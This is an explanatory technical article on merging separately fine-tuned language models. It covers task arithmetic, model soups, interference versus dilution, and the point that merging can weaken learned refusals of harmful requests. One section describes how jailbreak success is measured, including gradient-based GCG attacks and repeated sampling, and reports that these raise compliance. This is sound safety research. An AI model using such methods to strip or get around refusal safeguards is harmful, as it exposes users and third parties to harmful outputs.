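# Interference and safety loss when separately fine-tuned language models are merged

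## How language models are fine-tuned and what it means to merge them

Model merging combines several neural networks into one by arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that a network acquires in training. It requires no further training. The networks are usually copies of one language model that different teams have trained further on different material, such as mathematics or medical questions. The merged model combines what the copies learned and takes no more compute to run than any one of them. The practice is common, and *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) puts the share of merged models on one public leaderboard of open models at roughly 30%. However, the changes made to each copy can interfere with one another, and the merged model may comply with harmful requests that the original model declined.

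Merging is typically used to combine different skills, but a harder use is to combine what copies of the same model have learned in different places. Suppose a company runs copies of a model for many customers, and each copy keeps learning from the corrections of, for example, a hospital, a bank or a software team. After some months the company has a dozen models, each of which has learned things the others haven't, and wants to combine them into one. Retraining on the pooled records may cost too much, or the customers may not allow it. Crisostomi credits the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton with the observation that copies of a network, unlike people, can pass what they have learned to each other directly, as numbers, because they share a structure. This may no longer work once the copies have trained apart for a long time and some of what they have learned conflicts.

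### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) by passing the preceding text through many matrix multiplications. Most of the model's weights are the entries of those matrices, and even a small open model has billions of them. In pretraining, the model predicts tokens across a very large body of text, and after each batch an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Fine-tuning continues this process on a far smaller, selected set of examples.

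The Allen Institute for AI published every stage of training for its Olmo 3 family of models, which gives a sense of how large each stage is. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by two shorter stages of 50 to 100 billion tokens each. Post-training then had three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it is rewarded for answers that a program or another model can grade. Training the version with 32 billion weights took about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, at a rental price of about $2.75 million. About 47 of those days came before post-training. The team also ran one of the two shorter stages before post-training twice in parallel and merged the resulting models.

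Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each fine-tuned copy takes up as much storage as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a cheaper way. Their method freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices beside it, B with r columns and A with r rows, whose product has the same shape as W₀. The layer then computes with

W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA

where α is a fixed constant and r, the rank, is small. B starts at zero, so the model begins exactly where it was. A matrix 12,288 entries on a side, the width of the language model GPT-3, holds about 151 million weights, while a rank-4 pair for it holds 98,304. Hu and colleagues shrank a GPT-3 checkpoint from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes this way. The trained pair, called a LoRA adapter, can stay separate, or its owner can add the product into W₀ and get an ordinary model with no loss of speed. Adapters suit merging well,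 since what the fine-tuning run learned is a separate object from the start.

### How a model learns to refuse

Refusal, a model's trained tendency to decline harmful requests, comes mostly from post-training. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, put the same harmful requests to the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 at each stage and had another model judge the answers. On SORRY-Bench, a public collection of such requests, the pretrained model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. After supervised fine-tuning the figure was 3.0%, and for the finished Instruct model 3.9%. (The 39.0% probably understates the change, since a pretrained model often fails to follow a request of any kind.)

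To teach a model to refuse harmful requests, trainers mix such requests, each paired with a refusal, into the ordinary examples, and the model learns to imitate both. Preference tuning can reinforce this with pairs of answers in which the refusal is the better one. Little data is needed. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that refusals in about 5% of the examples are often enough for safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. By the count in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Olmo 3's supervised set had about 2.1 million examples, of which only 10,957 came from CoCoNot, a collection meant to teach models when not to comply.

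Later training can undo what so few examples taught. In tests by Latif and colleagues, preference tuning raised Olmo 3's unsafe rate again, even though the preference data included safety examples. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) gives a cleaner demonstration. It compares two copies of a model that differed only in the last stretch of pretraining text, which was general web pages for one and safety-related text for the other. Both copies then went through the same fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning on number puzzles. Their accuracy on the puzzles followed nearly the same path to about 40%, but the copy trained on safety text kept far more of its refusal behavior. Training on harmless data can therefore weaken refusal, and task accuracy doesn't show by how much.

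### The task vector and the merge formula

The base model is the shared starting model, and θ_base stands for the full list of its weights. A specialist is a copy of it fine-tuned on one task, domain or deployment. The specialist's task vector is the difference between the two:

τ = θ_specialist − θ_base

It has one entry for every weight, positive where fine-tuning raised the weight and negative where fine-tuning lowered it. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, write the common merging methods as one formula:

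θ_merged = θ_base + Σ λ_i f(τ_i)

The merge coefficient λ_i sets how strongly specialist i counts, and f is whatever a method does to each task vector before adding it. In task arithmetic f does nothing. If the coefficients also sum to 1, the result is a plain weighted average of the specialists, as in a model soup. Other methods delete the small entries, or delete entries at random and enlarge the rest. (The formula is a slight simplification, because some methods compute f from all the task vectors together.)

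If a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.58 in one specialist and 0.47 in another, its task-vector entries are +0.08 and −0.03. With both coefficients at 1, the merged weight is 0.55. With both at one half, it is 0.525, the average of the two specialists. In the second case, the first specialist's change of +0.08 shrinks to a net change of +0.025. The coefficient removes 0.04, and the other specialist's opposite change removes 0.015. These two losses call for different remedies, but a test of the merged model shows only their sum.

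Under this formula, the effect of merging on refusal also depends on which model was trained to refuse. If the base model is a finished chat model, refusal is part of θ_base and survives unless the task vectors undo it. If the base model is a raw pretrained model and one of the specialists is the chat model, refusal is part of a task vector, and a coefficient of one half scales it down along with the rest of that vector.

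LoRA adapters complicate merging because there are two ways to average them. One can average the products BA, as the formula prescribes, or average the B and A matrices separately and then multiply the results. The second method takes less computation but introduces cross terms such as B₁A₂, which multiply one adapter's B matrix by another's A matrix. Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts*, found that the two methods performed about equally well, which they attribute to the adapters' common starting values. The second method might work less well for adapters from unrelated sources.

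### What merging requires

Entry-by-entry addition makes sense only if the entries correspond, so the models must have the same architecture, with the same layers, of the same sizes, in the same order. A shared architecture isn't enough, because the order of the units within a layer is arbitrary. Shuffling the units, and the connecting weights to match, gives a network that computes exactly the same function from a very different list of numbers. Two networks that started from different random weights will almost surely have different orders, so averaging them mixes unrelated parts. Fine-tuning from a common base model keeps the units in place, which is why Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, call shared initialization the most important condition for merging.

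A common start also keeps the models close together. For two models θ₁ and θ₂ and a given loss function (a measure of error, lower being better), Song and Zheng give a standard bound: the averaged model's loss exceeds the average of the two models' losses by at most (β/8)·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where β limits how sharply the loss surface can curve. This maximum shrinks as the models get closer. The bound is less useful when the models specialize in different things. On a mathematics test, for example, the average includes the loss of the medical specialist, which may be poor at mathematics. The bound rules out the merged model doing far worse than both specialists, but it doesn't guarantee that the merged model keeps the better one's skill.

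### Ensembles, routers and joint training

Three alternatives to merging also use everything the specialists learned. An ensemble runs all of them on every input and averages their predicted probabilities, which multiplies the computation by the number of models. A router picks or mixes specialists separately for each input, so all of them must stay in storage. Joint training trains one model on the specialists' pooled data, so that data must be available.

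Lotfi and colleagues compared all of these using adapters for Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion weights. They trained ten adapters, each on a cluster of related tasks, and measured the average loss over 256 tasks without telling the system which task an input came from. A trained router did best, followed by the ensembles, merging with trained coefficients, and then the plain average. The plain average still beat a single adapter trained on all 256 tasks together, but this is limited evidence against joint training, since training one small adapter is a modest form of it. The trained router and the trained coefficients also needed examples from all the tasks, which an owner of separately deployed copies may not have.

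How far merging departs from joint training is partly a matter of mathematics. Let each specialist take one step of gradient descent on its whole dataset, with step size η. Its task vector is then −η∇L_i(θ_base), where ∇L_i is the slope of its loss. Adding the task vectors with a common coefficient λ gives

θ_base − λη Σ ∇L_i(θ_base)

and this is exactly one step of joint training with step size λη. From the second step on, the two differ. Joint training measures every slope at a common point, whereas each specialist measures its own at a place the others' lessons never touched. Crisostomi proves that the gap is of order η² and depends on the curvature of the losses. The proof assumes full passes over the data and a fixed step size, unlike the optimizers that people actually use on language models, so it works better as an explanation than as a guarantee. It does suggest that long separate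 training is where merging and joint training will disagree most.

### How safety is scored

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. Testers give the model a list of such requests, and a judge decides whether each response complies. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a classifier trained for the purpose, or another language model with written instructions. Ma and colleagues use 400 requests and count a success only when two separate classifiers both label the response unsafe. This rule matched their own labels on 84% of 100 responses they labeled by hand.

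The measured success rate of an attack depends on which judge scores the responses. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave identical model outputs to eight judges. For 520 responses from Llama 3, one classifier gave a success rate of 1.9% and another 7.7%, while a human annotator found 5.0%. The higher figure came largely from the classifier flagging refusals that mentioned bombs. Phrase matching makes a different mistake, counting an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla as a successful request for fake news because the response contains no refusal.

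Using one judge throughout doesn't fully solve this. If a judge catches a fraction t of truly harmful responses and wrongly flags a fraction u of harmless ones, a model whose true rate of harmful responses is a will have an average measured rate of t·a + u·(1 − a). *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models that both truly fail half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured failure rates are 60% and 46%, purely because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two models. A merged model may well write differently from its base model, so a gap of a few points between them is weak evidence of a real difference in safety. A merge can also damage a model so badly that it looks safe because it no longer answers anything properly, so a safety score needs to be read alongside a capability score.

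A test is static when the prompts are fixed and adaptive when the tester adjusts them to the model. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, but they try only a few of the many possible wordings, usually once each. Even repeating a request unchanged can make at least one success much more likely. If a request succeeds one time in a hundred, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled a Llama 2 chat model's answers to 160 unaltered requests 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests.

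A determined tester also learns from each response. One well-known attack, GCG, uses the model's gradients to search for a string of characters that makes compliance more likely when added to the request. Such attacks may work because refusal depends heavily on the first few words of the answer, as Ma and colleagues note from earlier research. Once an input gets the model past a refusing opening, the model is unlikely to refuse later. They ran GCG on two unmerged chat models with 50 requests. Compliance rose from 24% under fixed prompts to 48% under attack for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 20% to 22% for Llama-3.1-8B. Fifty requests leave a wide margin of error, but the gap between the models grew from 4 percentage points under fixed prompts to 26 under attack.

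A model with a good static safety score can still fail to refuse newly worded harmful prompts, even ones that nobody has tuned to it. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports that five widely used models scored 93% or more on a static safety leaderboard but refused fewer than 70% of freshly generated harmful prompts. Part of that gap arises because the leaderboard averages refusal tests with tests of something else. Adaptive scores depend on how many tries and how much computing the attacker gets, so two of them are comparable only when these limits were the same.

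## Model soups and task arithmetic

Two 2022 papers with several authors in common set the pattern for most later merging methods. The first averaged models that had all learned the same task, and the second added the task vectors of models that had learned different tasks. The arithmetic is nearly the same, but success at averaging models trained on one task is only weak evidence that combining models trained on different tasks will work.

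### Averaging models that learned the same task

People who fine-tune a model often run the training many times with different settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. They usually keep the run that scores best on held-out data and discard the rest. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged the runs instead. A uniform soup is the plain average of all of them. A greedy soup is more selective:

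1. Sort the models by accuracy on held-out data, and start the soup with the best one.
2. Average the next model on the list with those already in the soup.
3. Keep that model if held-out accuracy is at least as high as before, and drop it otherwise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to the end of the list.

On the held-out data, a greedy soup can't do worse than the best single model, because it starts there.

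The main test used 72 copies of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. All 72 were fine-tuned on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The researchers also tested them on five variants of ImageNet with less familiar images, such as sketches.

| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Average on the five variants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best single model | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
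| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Ensemble | 81.19% | 50.77% |

The greedy soup kept only five of the 72 models and came close to the ensemble. With ViT-G, a larger image model, a greedy soup of 14 of 58 runs reached 90.94% on ImageNet, a record at the time. The single model that scored best on held-out data reached 90.72%. Gains on text were smaller. For the language model BERT, the greedy soup tied with the best of 32 runs on two tasks and beat it by 0.5 and 0.7 points on two others.

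All the models in a soup learned the same task, so averaging mostly removed variation between runs. Suppose each task vector is s + e_i, where s is the change that the task requires and e_i is the noise from run i. If the noise terms are independent and of similar size, averaging n vectors shrinks the noise in proportion to 1/√n, while s stays the same. If the n models instead learned different tasks, with required changes s_1 to s_n, the average contains only s_i/n of each. Every skill then suffers dilution, the loss caused by scaling down a specialist's own update. The success of soups therefore doesn't show that averaging can combine skills.

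### Why averaged weights work at all

A network's output isn't a linear function of its weights, so there is no general reason why the midpoint between two good networks should be any good. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, studied when it is. They trained an image network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the data in a different random order. Then they measured the error of the networks on the straight line between the two results,

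θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂, for α from 0 to 1.

The error barrier is the highest error along this line minus the average error at its two ends. Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the barrier is close to zero, which in these experiments meant below 2 percentage points.

When the copies split at the start of training, all but the smallest network had a large barrier, with error midway between the copies as high as random guessing. The barrier disappeared when the copies split later, after 3% of training for a small network on small images and 20% for a larger one on ImageNet.

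Fine-tuned copies split even later, after pretraining is complete. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found no barrier between two image models fine-tuned from one pretrained model. Two models trained from scratch on the same data had a clear barrier between them, even when both started from the same random weights. On a set of clip-art images, the fine-tuned pair's weights were 178 apart, against 822 for the pair trained from scratch. So the shared starting point has to be a trained model.

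Linear connectivity isn't guaranteed even between fine-tuned models. Wortsman and colleagues found barriers between some of their runs, mainly those with high learning rates, which helps explain why the uniform soup did worse than the best single model on ImageNet. For text tasks, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that models fine-tuned from one pretrained model can end up in a few separate low-loss regions, and that models in the same region tend to generalize to unfamiliar data in the same way. Two fine-tuned models can therefore do equally well on familiar data and still be poor candidates for averaging. The very large number of weights in current language models may make connectivity more likely, according to *Task Vector Descent* (2026), but it doesn't ensure that any two fine-tuned models will merge well.

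Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, examined what happens inside an averaged model when the two original models learned different tasks. They compared the models' features, the internal numbers that each layer passes to the next. In many cases, the averaged model's features were close to the average of the two specialists' features at every layer. The averaged model then behaves much like an ensemble of the two, which explains why it doesn't break down. However, an average of features includes only half of each specialist's change, which may not be enough to keep both skills.

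### Adding, subtracting and combining task vectors

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task vector and three operations on it: addition, negation and analogy.

"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" tested the addition of task vectors on eight CLIP models, each fine-tuned for one task, such as recognizing car models, traffic signs, handwritten digits or satellite images. Merged pairs kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. A single model trained jointly on the eight tasks reached 99.4% of the specialists' accuracy.

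These percentages make merging look better than it is, because CLIP already does fairly well on many of the tasks before any fine-tuning. A stricter measure is the recovery rate, the share of the specialists' gains over the base model that the merged model keeps. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) repeated the eight-task merge, and its results allow a rough estimate of this rate. Its largest CLIP model averaged 64.4% before fine-tuning and 85.1% after the merge, while the specialists of Ilharco and colleagues averaged 94.0%, which gives a recovery rate of about 70%. For the smallest model the three figures are 48.4%, 71.4% and 90.2%, or a recovery rate of about 55%.

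Addition also worked for text. Ilharco and colleagues downloaded six T5 language models that other people had fine-tuned for tasks such as summarizing news and answering questions. Merged pairs kept 96.7% of the individual models' performance on average, though results varied more between pairs than they did for images.

Results for more recent language models are less encouraging. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) compared merged models with their base model on standard benchmarks. For a Llama model with 3 billion weights, only 20% of two-specialist merges beat the base model, which is much easier than matching the specialists. The share rose to 80% with four specialists and 100% with six or more. In three of the four model families, merges of at least four specialists also reliably beat the best single specialist. But these results are averages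 over general benchmarks, which can improve even when a merged model loses much of what one specialist learned.

Negation subtracts a task vector to remove a behavior. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments, which made 57% of its outputs toxic, and then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments reduced it only to 1.8%, and a random vector of the same size had no effect. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. The rise was small partly because the researchers used the largest scaling coefficient that kept it within 0.5. The effect on toxicity was weaker in smaller models. In GPT-2 Small, the toxic share fell from 3.7% to 2.5%.

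Subtracting a task vector can weaken an unwanted behavior, so adding one might strengthen a wanted behavior, and some later methods add a vector for safety. The same arithmetic can also weaken wanted behaviors, including refusal.

Analogy combines three task vectors to stand in for a fourth. Suppose that a developer wants a model to judge whether Amazon reviews are positive, but has labels only for Yelp reviews. The developer can train one specialist on the labeled Yelp reviews and two more that merely learn to continue the text of Yelp and Amazon reviews. The combination is then

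τ = τ_Yelp labels + (τ_Amazon text − τ_Yelp text)

Analogies seem to work, but their benefits are modest. For a mid-sized T5 model, an analogy raised accuracy on Amazon reviews from 90.8%, for the Yelp specialist alone, to 92.7%. Training on labeled Amazon reviews gave 93.2%. The 1.9-point gain from the analogy was the largest in six such tests, and the smallest was 0.1 points. In a similar experiment with photographs and sketches, analogies added 3.4 points on average, about as much as collecting and labeling a hundred examples.

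### Choosing the merge coefficient

Ilharco and colleagues multiplied the sum of the task vectors by a single merge coefficient λ. They tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and kept the one that did best on held-out data. Values between 0.3 and 0.5 were often close to the best. A plain average of eight task vectors corresponds to λ = 0.125, so these values give each specialist 2.4 to 4 times its weight in an average.

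The best value of λ is a compromise, because a small λ makes each specialist's update too weak, while a λ close to 1 also applies the seven other updates, which may interfere with it, at nearly full strength. A separate coefficient for each specialist could help, but eight coefficients with 21 possible values each give about 38 billion combinations.

How the specialists are trained also affects the merged model. Higher learning rates reduced the accuracy of merged models more steeply than that of the specialists themselves. Long training added little. For one pair of image tasks, task vectors from a few hundred steps into a 2,000-step run merged about as well as the final ones. Teams may therefore want to use lower learning rates and shorter runs for specialists they plan to merge than for those they plan to use separately.

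Choosing λ also requires held-out examples from every task, and those examples may be better used to train the merged model further. In *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) set aside a tenth of each task's training data and used it either to find the best coefficients or to train the merged model a little further. Further training gave better results for every merging method they tried, on image tasks and on language tasks with small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models. On the image tasks, it did so even with only one example per category. For a small CLIP model and nine tasks, it raised the accuracy of a plain task-arithmetic merge by 17.7 points.

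The reason is that changing the coefficients can only produce combinations of the existing task vectors, and the better weights were not among them. When Yang and colleagues applied only the part of the improvement that such combinations could express, accuracy didn't rise. On the image tasks, even training the unmerged base model on the held-out data beat task arithmetic with its best coefficients, though starting from the merged model was better still. So an owner who has data from every task should probably merge and then train briefly. Merging alone makes most sense without such data, but then there is also no good way to choose λ.

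### When addition would be exact

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues worked out what would have to be true for task vectors to add without disturbing each other. Let f(x; θ) be the output of a model with weights θ on input x, and let D_i be the set of inputs that belong to task i. The sets must not overlap. Addition is exact if

- f(x; θ_base + Σ λ_j τ_j) = f(x; θ_base + λ_i τ_i) for every x in D_i, and
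- f(x; θ_base + Σ λ_j τ_j) = f(x; θ_base) for every x outside all the tasks.

Weight disentanglement means that each task vector changes the model's outputs only on its own task's inputs. It doesn't guarantee good performance, since λ_i may still be too small for the specialist's skill to show.

The disentanglement error measures how far a model departs from this condition. For two tasks, it is the share of task 1's inputs on which adding τ₂ changes the prediction, plus the share of task 2's inputs on which adding τ₁ does. The predictions being compared use the same coefficients, so the error captures the effect of the other specialist and excludes dilution. In CLIP, the error was small near the base model and grew when the coefficients exceeded 1, which fits the finding that the best coefficients are usually below 1.

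An exactly disentangled merge would preserve a chat model's refusals if harmful requests lie outside every specialist's task. Real specialists can break this condition before they are merged, as the number puzzle experiments showed. The condition also can't cover two deployments that learned different answers to the same question, because their inputs overlap and no single output can match both.

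### How far real fine-tuning falls short

An early explanation for task arithmetic was that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the outputs respond almost linearly:

f(x; θ_base + τ) ≈ f(x; θ_base) + τ·∇f(x; θ_base)

where ∇f lists how sensitive the output is to each weight. If this held, the effects of several task vectors would simply add up. To test it, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues replaced CLIP with this linear approximation and applied the same eight task vectors. For the smallest model, accuracy after the merge fell from 71.4% to 57.1%, so task arithmetic must also depend on the non-linear part of the network.

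Linearity does help, though. Fine-tuning the linear approximation itself brought the merged model to 76.5%. The gain was smaller for the largest model, from 85.1% to 88.5%.

Even with perfect linearity, addition is exact only if the second task vector doesn't change the model's outputs on the first task, which requires τ₂·∇f(x; θ_base) = 0 for every x in D₁. This condition differs from the better-known near-orthogonality of task vectors, τ₁·τ₂ ≈ 0, which Ilharco and colleagues found for most pairs of their image tasks. They speculated that near-orthogonality keeps interference low. It may well help, but it compares the task vectors only with each other and not with the gradients that determine how the outputs change. Orthogonal task vectors can also have many sign conflicts, where one vector raises a weight and the other lowers it.

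Whatever disentanglement exists seems to come from pretraining. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the eight-task merge with randomly initialized networks. For the smallest network, the specialists averaged 48.5% on their own tasks, but the merged model got 5.5%, barely above the untrained network's 5.3%.

The most direct evidence on linearity in language models comes from *Leveraging Submodule Linearity Enhances Task Arithmetic Performance in LLMs* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights for mathematics, coding and translation, then tested whether applying a given fraction of a task vector moved the outputs by the same fraction. It did so in almost none of the complete models, but single layers and the parts within them were almost perfectly linear as long as their inputs stayed fixed. They found the same difference between complete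 models and their parts when they merged two or three specialists and applied a measure from Zhou and colleagues.

A network's output can be non-linear in its weights even when every layer is linear. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, both of which equal 1 in the base model. One specialist raises a to 1.2 and another raises b to 1.2, so each multiplies its input by 1.2. Adding the two changes in output predicts a factor of 1.4 for the merged model, but the actual factor is 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. The extra 0.04 comes from the two updates acting together, and no test of either specialist alone would reveal it. In a language model, each layer's output feeds the next, so such effects can build up through the network.

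Dai and colleagues used the linearity of a model's parts to calculate separate merge coefficients for each part, using only 30 examples per task. Their method outperformed ordinary task arithmetic, but it can't remove effects that arise between layers.

Another approach changes the fine-tuning itself. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) adds a penalty that discourages a specialist's training from changing the model's behavior on the other tasks. The penalty requires no data from those tasks, only a compact summary of how sensitive the model's behavior on them is to weight changes. However, specialists must be trained with the penalty, using a linear approximation of the model, so the method can't help merge ordinary specialists that already exist.

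## What interference is and how it is measured

Interference is the loss of a specialist's behavior caused by the other specialists' updates when the models are merged. It differs from dilution, which would occur even if the other updates had no effect. Researchers have looked for interference in the weights, in the outputs of single layers and in the performance of whole models, and these measures often disagree.

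### Separating interference from dilution

Suppose that two specialists, A and B, enter a merge with the same coefficient λ. Specialist A's weights are θ_base + τ_A, and the merged model's weights are θ_base + λτ_A + λτ_B. The step from A to the merged model is therefore

d = (λ − 1)τ_A + λτ_B

The first part takes away some of A's own update, and the second part adds B's. If A has converged, it sits at a minimum of its own loss, where the slope is zero, and a small step d raises that loss by about ½ dᵀH_A d. Here H_A is the matrix of second derivatives of A's loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying out gives

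½(1 − λ)² τ_AᵀH_Aτ_A + ½λ² τ_BᵀH_Aτ_B − λ(1 − λ) τ_AᵀH_Aτ_B

The first term is dilution, since it doesn't contain τ_B. The other two vanish if B's update is zero, so together they are interference. The term with λ² is never negative at a minimum of A's loss, but the last term can be positive or negative. When B's update resembles A's in the directions where A's loss curves, the last term offsets some of the rise in loss from dilution. At λ = 1 there is no dilution, and the whole rise in loss is ½ τ_BᵀH_Aτ_B.

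Perpendicular task vectors can still interfere under this formula. Suppose a model has only two weights, and A's update changes the first by 1 while B's changes the second by 1. The task vectors are perpendicular, and there is no sign conflict because they change different weights. If the curvature of A's loss is 1 along the first weight and 4 along the second, then with λ at one half, dilution adds 0.125 to A's loss and interference adds 0.5. A's training may have left the second weight unchanged because it was already right for A's task, and merging in B's update then moves it.

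B's update is harmless to A if it lies entirely in directions where A's loss is flat, so that H_Aτ_B = 0. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues give a similar condition, that one task vector shouldn't change the outputs on another task's inputs. Song and Zheng's averaging bound is cruder because it treats every direction as equally harmful.

How much a change to a model's weights harms it depends heavily on the direction of the change. In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) moved a specialist's weights either toward a merged model or the same distance in a random direction. The random move had almost no effect. The move toward the merged model clearly hurt specialists trained on example answers but hardly affected those trained by reinforcement learning. The distance between two models is therefore a poor guide to how much merging them will hurt performance.

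The random direction is a useful control, but it doesn't isolate interference, because moving toward the merged model also undoes part of the specialist's own update. A better control is the model θ_base + λτ_A, which has A's update at its merged strength and nothing from B. If specialist A scores 90 on its task, this control scores 80 and the merged model scores 65, then diluting A's update lowers the score by 10 points and interference from B lowers it by another 15.

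The curvature formula fails in several situations:

- It holds only for small steps, and supervised fine-tuning often produces large ones.
- It assumes that A has converged. Many people stop fine-tuning early, which leaves a slope, and B's update can then raise or lower A's loss in direct proportion to its size.
- It predicts loss rather than behavior. A model's loss can rise for a while without changing any of its answers, and then many answers may change at once.
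- It covers only what A's loss measures. If A's training data contained no harmful requests, A needn't be at a minimum for refusal, and H_A contains no information about how easily B's update could remove it.

### Small updates, opposite signs and unequal sizes

Estimating A's curvature requires A's data, which the person doing the merge may not have. Many proposed measures therefore use only the task vectors. *TIES-MERGING* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a popular merging method, identified two sources of interference: small, redundant updates and sign conflicts.

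To test for redundancy, Yadav and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion weights separately on eleven tasks, training only a small set of added scaling factors. They kept the largest 20% of the entries in each task vector and reset the rest to zero. Average performance stayed about the same, so most of the changes had done little for the specialist's own task. They argue that these small changes still harm a merge by pulling down the average at weights that matter to another specialist. By the definitions used here, this is mostly dilution. If one of ten specialists changes a weight by 0.10 and the other nine don't change it, the average change is 0.01, and the other nine updates contributed nothing to the reduction.

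Sign conflicts fit the definition of interference better, since one update cancels another, but their effect depends on the size of the entries. When Yadav and colleagues randomly flipped signs among the largest 20% or 30% of entries, performance fell steadily as they flipped more. Flipping signs among the remaining entries had little effect. A raw count of sign conflicts weights all entries equally, so most of the conflicts it includes have little effect on performance.

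Sign conflicts also can't show which models learned contradictory things, because models fine-tuned on the same task can conflict about as often as models fine-tuned on different tasks. Yadav and colleagues found this for three tasks, using ten BERT models per task that other people had fine-tuned. When they kept every entry, almost 80% of the weights had a sign conflict between at least two of the ten models. They suspect that a large network has many ways to learn the same task, and that each training run finds a different one.

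For comparison with these figures, two random signs disagree half the time, and ten random signs include at least one disagreement 99.8% of the time. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, measured sign agreement between two copies of Qwen3-8B trained by reinforcement learning to operate simulated apps, one on easy tasks and the other on harder ones. Where both copies had changed a weight appreciably, the signs of their changes agreed 51.9% of the time, which is close to chance. The merged models still did about as well as a model trained jointly on both sets of tasks. This is weak evidence that the conflicts were harmless, because all the trained models completed only 12% to 16% of the 168 test tasks, and differences of one or two tasks are within the noise. On a finer score that gives partial credit, the merged models did worse than the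 separate specialists.

Near-chance sign conflict is also expected when task vectors are nearly perpendicular. If the entries follow a normal distribution, two vectors with cosine c have opposite signs at a fraction arccos(c)/π of the weights. This fraction is 50% for a cosine of 0 and about 48% for a cosine of 0.06. McClendon measured cosines of 0.06 to 0.10. In such cases, sign conflict adds almost no information beyond the cosine.

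Researchers disagree about how well the cosine between task vectors measures interference. According to McClendon's review of earlier work, one group artificially raised the cosine while keeping each specialist's performance the same, and the merged model collapsed. Another group found only a weak correlation between cosine and merge success. Two task vectors with a small overall cosine can still overlap heavily in the few directions where each makes its largest changes.

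Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple before Integration*, trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems, one with example answers and the other with reinforcement learning. The two task vectors had opposite signs at 44.91% of the weights. Yuan and colleagues call this severe interference, but the percentage is slightly lower than chance would produce.

They also report that pruning reduces the conflict. When they kept only the largest 10% of the reinforcement-learning entries, 48.33% of those entries conflicted with the full supervised vector. When they also kept only the largest 10% of the supervised entries, the figure fell to 7.1%. However, this is a share of all the remaining reinforcement-learning entries, most of which probably no longer had a supervised entry to conflict with. If the positions and signs were random, the share would be 5%. Pruning removes conflicts,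 apparently by leaving fewer weights that both vectors change, and there is no sign that the remaining entries agree more often.

The difference in size may be a bigger problem. The supervised task vector was about 30 times as long as the reinforcement-learning one. The λ² term grows with the square of the other update's length, so at equal curvature the supervised update would damage the reinforcement-learning specialist about 900 times as much as the reinforcement-learning update would damage the supervised specialist. A small update can still carry an important skill, and two standard merging methods did poorly on this pair. Yuan and colleagues instead gave each task vector its own coefficient.

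### Measuring interference in a layer's outputs

A weight change matters only if the layer's inputs bring it into play. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Whoever Started the Interference Should End It*, therefore define interference by a layer's outputs. For a specialist A and a layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix, their measure is

E‖(τ_m − τ_A)x‖²

where τ_m is the merged model's total change to that layer, τ_A is the specialist's, and E means the average over A's inputs. This is the curvature formula again, applied to one layer with squared error as the loss. The curvature then comes from the inputs, and a change in a direction where A's inputs never point costs nothing.

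The measure also includes dilution. If specialist A's update were scaled by one half and no other specialist were merged in, the measure would be E‖½τ_Ax‖², which is above zero. Comparing the merged layer with λτ_A instead of τ_A would isolate interference in the sense used here.

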